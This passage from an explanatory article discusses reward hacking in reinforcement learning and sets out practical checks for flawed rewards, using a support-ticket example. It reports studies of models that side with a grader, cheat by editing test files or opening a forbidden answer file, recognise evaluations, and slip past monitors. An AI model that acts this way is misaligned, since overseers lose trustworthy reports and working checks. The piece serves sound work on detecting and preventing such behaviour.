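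Honesty is a loaded subject, so the researchers also tested purely stylistic choices, such as whether Python code uses single or double quotation marks. They wrote thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was OpenAI's leadership, users or, as a control, EU law. They made the preferences conflict because a model that learns only that the grader prefers double quotes might attribute the same preference to users.

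Each of four versions of o3 had 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more often as reinforcement learning went on. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities. Better recall of the documents is unlikely to explain the increase, because it would probably have affected both kinds of conflict.

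The study also offers evidence that learning specific exploits changes a model more broadly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they cheated by changing the test files. The documents never mentioned changing test files, yet beliefs about which loops the grader favoured shifted the choices of the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

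All the evidence about o3 comes from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and on two of the four main tests the increase was small or uncertain. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. However, Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable measurements, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the documents didn't work. The Olmo result is still a reason not to assume that every run of reinforcement learning produces a reward-seeker.

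### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking does grow during some runs, the mix of training tasks may help explain which ones. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

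Training on more environments reduces how often a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced. If a run has 10,000 rollouts split evenly across ten environments, such a trick can be reinforced at most 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, it can be reinforced at most ten times. A strategy that works in every environment can be reinforced up to 10,000 times in either case.

The count assumes that reinforcement in one environment carries over to the others. The earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* makes this assumption explicit. In that model, a variety of environments favours reasoning about reward if such reasoning helps on average and transfers between environments at least as well as direct skill does. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail over direct skill. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly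 doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. *Physics of RL* calls this last assumption unrealistic.

Readers of the post raised two objections that also apply to the general argument. First, reasoning about the grader takes effort, so if a model still needs the skill for each task, training should favour the skill alone. Second, arithmetic is also useful in many environments, so training in varied environments favours general strategies of every kind, including the ones the developer wants. Reward-seeking gains an edge only where the grader departs from the task or where guessing what it rewards is an easier way to get a high score.

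Researchers could settle some of this by measuring traits during training. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the Price equation closely tracked the traits they sampled during GRPO training, so the method works at least on small models. Apollo Research tested its framework on several training pipelines.

The four studies suggest that a flawed reward teaches more than one trick, but they differ on how far the misbehavior spreads. In Anthropic's 2025 study it spread to unrelated tasks, while Hacker Opus misbehaved only when it saw a grader, as expected of a model that acts on its beliefs about grading. The starting models and the environments both differed, and either could explain the different results. Apollo's prediction makes the environments a plausible cause, but none of these studies tested that prediction on Hacker Opus.

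### Checks before training

Because a flaw can teach more than it seems to, it pays to find it before the first update. The cheapest check is to write some bad responses by hand and score them. Suppose the company is about to use the final-stage reward F × C × (1 + 0.2Q), where F is valid JSON, C is right content and Q is the judge's score for the summary. For the email about the double payment, it gets:

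| Hand-written ticket | F | C | Q | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a specific summary | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.18 |
| Correct, with a blank summary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Urgency "low" instead of "high" | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Category field that lists every category | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.18 |

The last ticket should score 0 but gets the same score as the correct one. The code only checks that the right category appears somewhere in the field, so a model could earn full marks for content without reading the email. Requiring an exact match fixes this.

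The comparison has to be with a good response to the same email, because GRPO uses only the differences within a group. The blank summary passes this test, since 1.00 is less than 1.18. A few good tickets written in unusual ways are also worth scoring, because if the code rejects "Billing" for its capital letter, training will punish correct answers.

The second check is to sample groups from the starting model and confirm that scores differ within each group. This reveals the share of silent groups and can expose a component that has no effect on training, such as Q when the judge gives every summary the same score. The company should also have the judge score some summaries twice. If two scores for the same summary differ as much as the scores for different summaries, most of the variation is noise.

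### Checks during training

When the reward rises while accuracy on held-out tasks falls, Verma first looks at the separate components of the reward and then audits the model's behaviour. Better summaries can hide a fall in the share of usable tickets in the total reward, even though Q has a small weight. Separate curves for F, C and Q would show the fall at once. The log should also keep the email and the full response next to the scores, for example as one JSON object per line. If the company later corrects the reward, it can then rescore old rollouts and see when the problem began.

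Component curves can't reveal a habit that no component measures, so somebody has to read rollouts. The highest-scoring rollouts are the best ones to read. Suppose 10% of tickets contain a made-up order number. A reader needs 29 randomly chosen tickets for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But if made-up numbers always raise the score, the top ticket in a group of eight contains one whenever any of the eight does, which happens in 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% of groups. Reading the top ticket from each of four groups then gives a 97% chance. The reader also needs the customer's email, because a made-up number looks normal on its own.

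Reading transcripts is less reliable when the evidence lies in the model's reasoning. On evaluations of reward-seeking, the two o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues examined reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the model's writing nor the prompt mentioned grading.

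The company should also track a measure that isn't in the reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tracked repetition, measured by how often a model reuses the same sequences of words. Training Qwen3-4B with an ordinary rubric reward raised its repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, a sign that the model was exploiting a judge that overlooked repeated wording. Strings of stray symbols also appeared mid-sentence in some stories.

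A few lines of code could count the ticket summaries that contain a customer's card number. If this happens in one ticket in a thousand, a person reading a sample is unlikely to see it. But someone has to think of a problem before they can write code to check for it, so reading summaries is still useful for finding common problems that nobody anticipated.

An outside measure stops being independent once the company adds it to the reward, so the company needs to keep some measures out of it. Those measures also have to differ from the reward in substance. OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o failed in this respect because both the trial and the reward used thumbs ratings.

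### Checks after training

Developers should test a finished model on tasks scored by a different checker from the one used in training. Suppose the category labels in the training data come from the first support agent who opened each email. If these agents often file late refunds under "billing" although the returns team handles them, the model learns the same mistake. Earlier checks may well miss it, because they use the same labels and the tickets look reasonable. A test set labelled with the team that eventually closed each case would expose it.

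The test also has to be large enough. Verma describes a comparison whose ranking changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500. For a model that is right half the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500.

Some flaws would get past all six checks. In the company's old emails, customers who threatened to cancel nearly always had an urgent problem, so the reward taught the model to mark such threats as urgent. After launch, customers learn that a threat gets a faster reply and start adding one to routine questions. The checks miss this because they used only emails from before launch, when such threats were still a reliable sign of urgency. Only continued testing on new emails would reveal the change.

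More capable models are harder to test this way, because a test with a different checker still looks like a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference openly in a prompt, some models recognised the setup and chose what they thought the evaluators wanted to see. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning instead. They suggest repeating the measurement during training, where a sudden rise in siding with the grader could be an early warning of reward hacking. The full procedure requires 36 fine-tuned copies per version, which few developers outside the large laboratories could afford.

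### Do repairs reduce hacking?

Some recent models cheat much less than others. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on tests by the security company Gray Swan, which gave agents a chance to cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Several other developers' models cheated at least 10% of the time. Gray Swan warns that even a small rate adds up, since agents get such chances many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 chances a day would cheat about once a day.

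These figures show that low rates are possible, but they compare finished models and don't identify which training change lowered the rates. The rates also depend on the scenarios tested. In Hoang's chess test, an Astra model used an engine that seemed off limits in every game until the prompt clearly prohibited it.

Studies that change the training give more direct evidence. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a method that combines pairwise comparison of responses with a curriculum lowered the repetition score to 7.52, compared with 11.51 for the untrained model. Because the method introduces both changes together, either could explain the lower score.

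The AI company Goodfire adds signals from inside the model to its reward. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which models solved mathematics puzzles with an answer file available and an instruction not to open it. Under ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire penalised them using a probe, a small model that recognises patterns of internal activity associated with reward hacking. The company says this sharply reduces cheating, but so far it has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest systems.

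The main objection to all such repairs is that they remove the hacks a developer can detect and leave the rest. Training then favours whatever still works, which may be subtler. The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty gives a sense of how serious this is. Suppose the starting model makes up an order number in 10% of tickets and an innocent-sounding reason for the double payment, such as a frozen website, in another 1%. The judge gives each kind an extra 0.04 of reward. The company then sets the reward to zero for any number that isn't in the email:

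| Best policy with β = 0.04 | Made-up order number | Made-up reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 23% | 2.3% |
| After the repair | about 0% | 3.0% |

The subtler habit becomes slightly more common, but the total share of tickets with made-up details falls from about 25% to 3%, so the repair is clearly worth making. Without the drift penalty, though, the best policy after the repair would make up a reason in every ticket. The objection therefore matters most in long runs with little or no penalty, as in much of current practice.

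This applies especially to penalties based on a monitor, such as Goodfire's probe. Training against a monitor rewards a model for not cheating, but it also rewards cheating that the monitor doesn't recognise. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that alignment training in general may only teach a reward-seeker what the particular grader rewards, and that the training has nothing to penalise wherever the model predicts the grader correctly. A second monitor that never affects the reward gives the developer some chance of noticing cheating that the first one misses.

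Developers can also train for good conduct directly. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and the gains persisted when people tried to break them. Broad generalisation can therefore help developers as well as harm them, though these results don't show whether such training would undo habits already learned from a flawed reward.

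A corrected reward can't be relied on to undo them either, since it affects only the responses it scores differently from the old one. When the ticket company repairs its check for made-up numbers, it is safer to go back to a version of the model from before the habit appeared and retrain from there, which takes little compute for a run of a few hundred steps.
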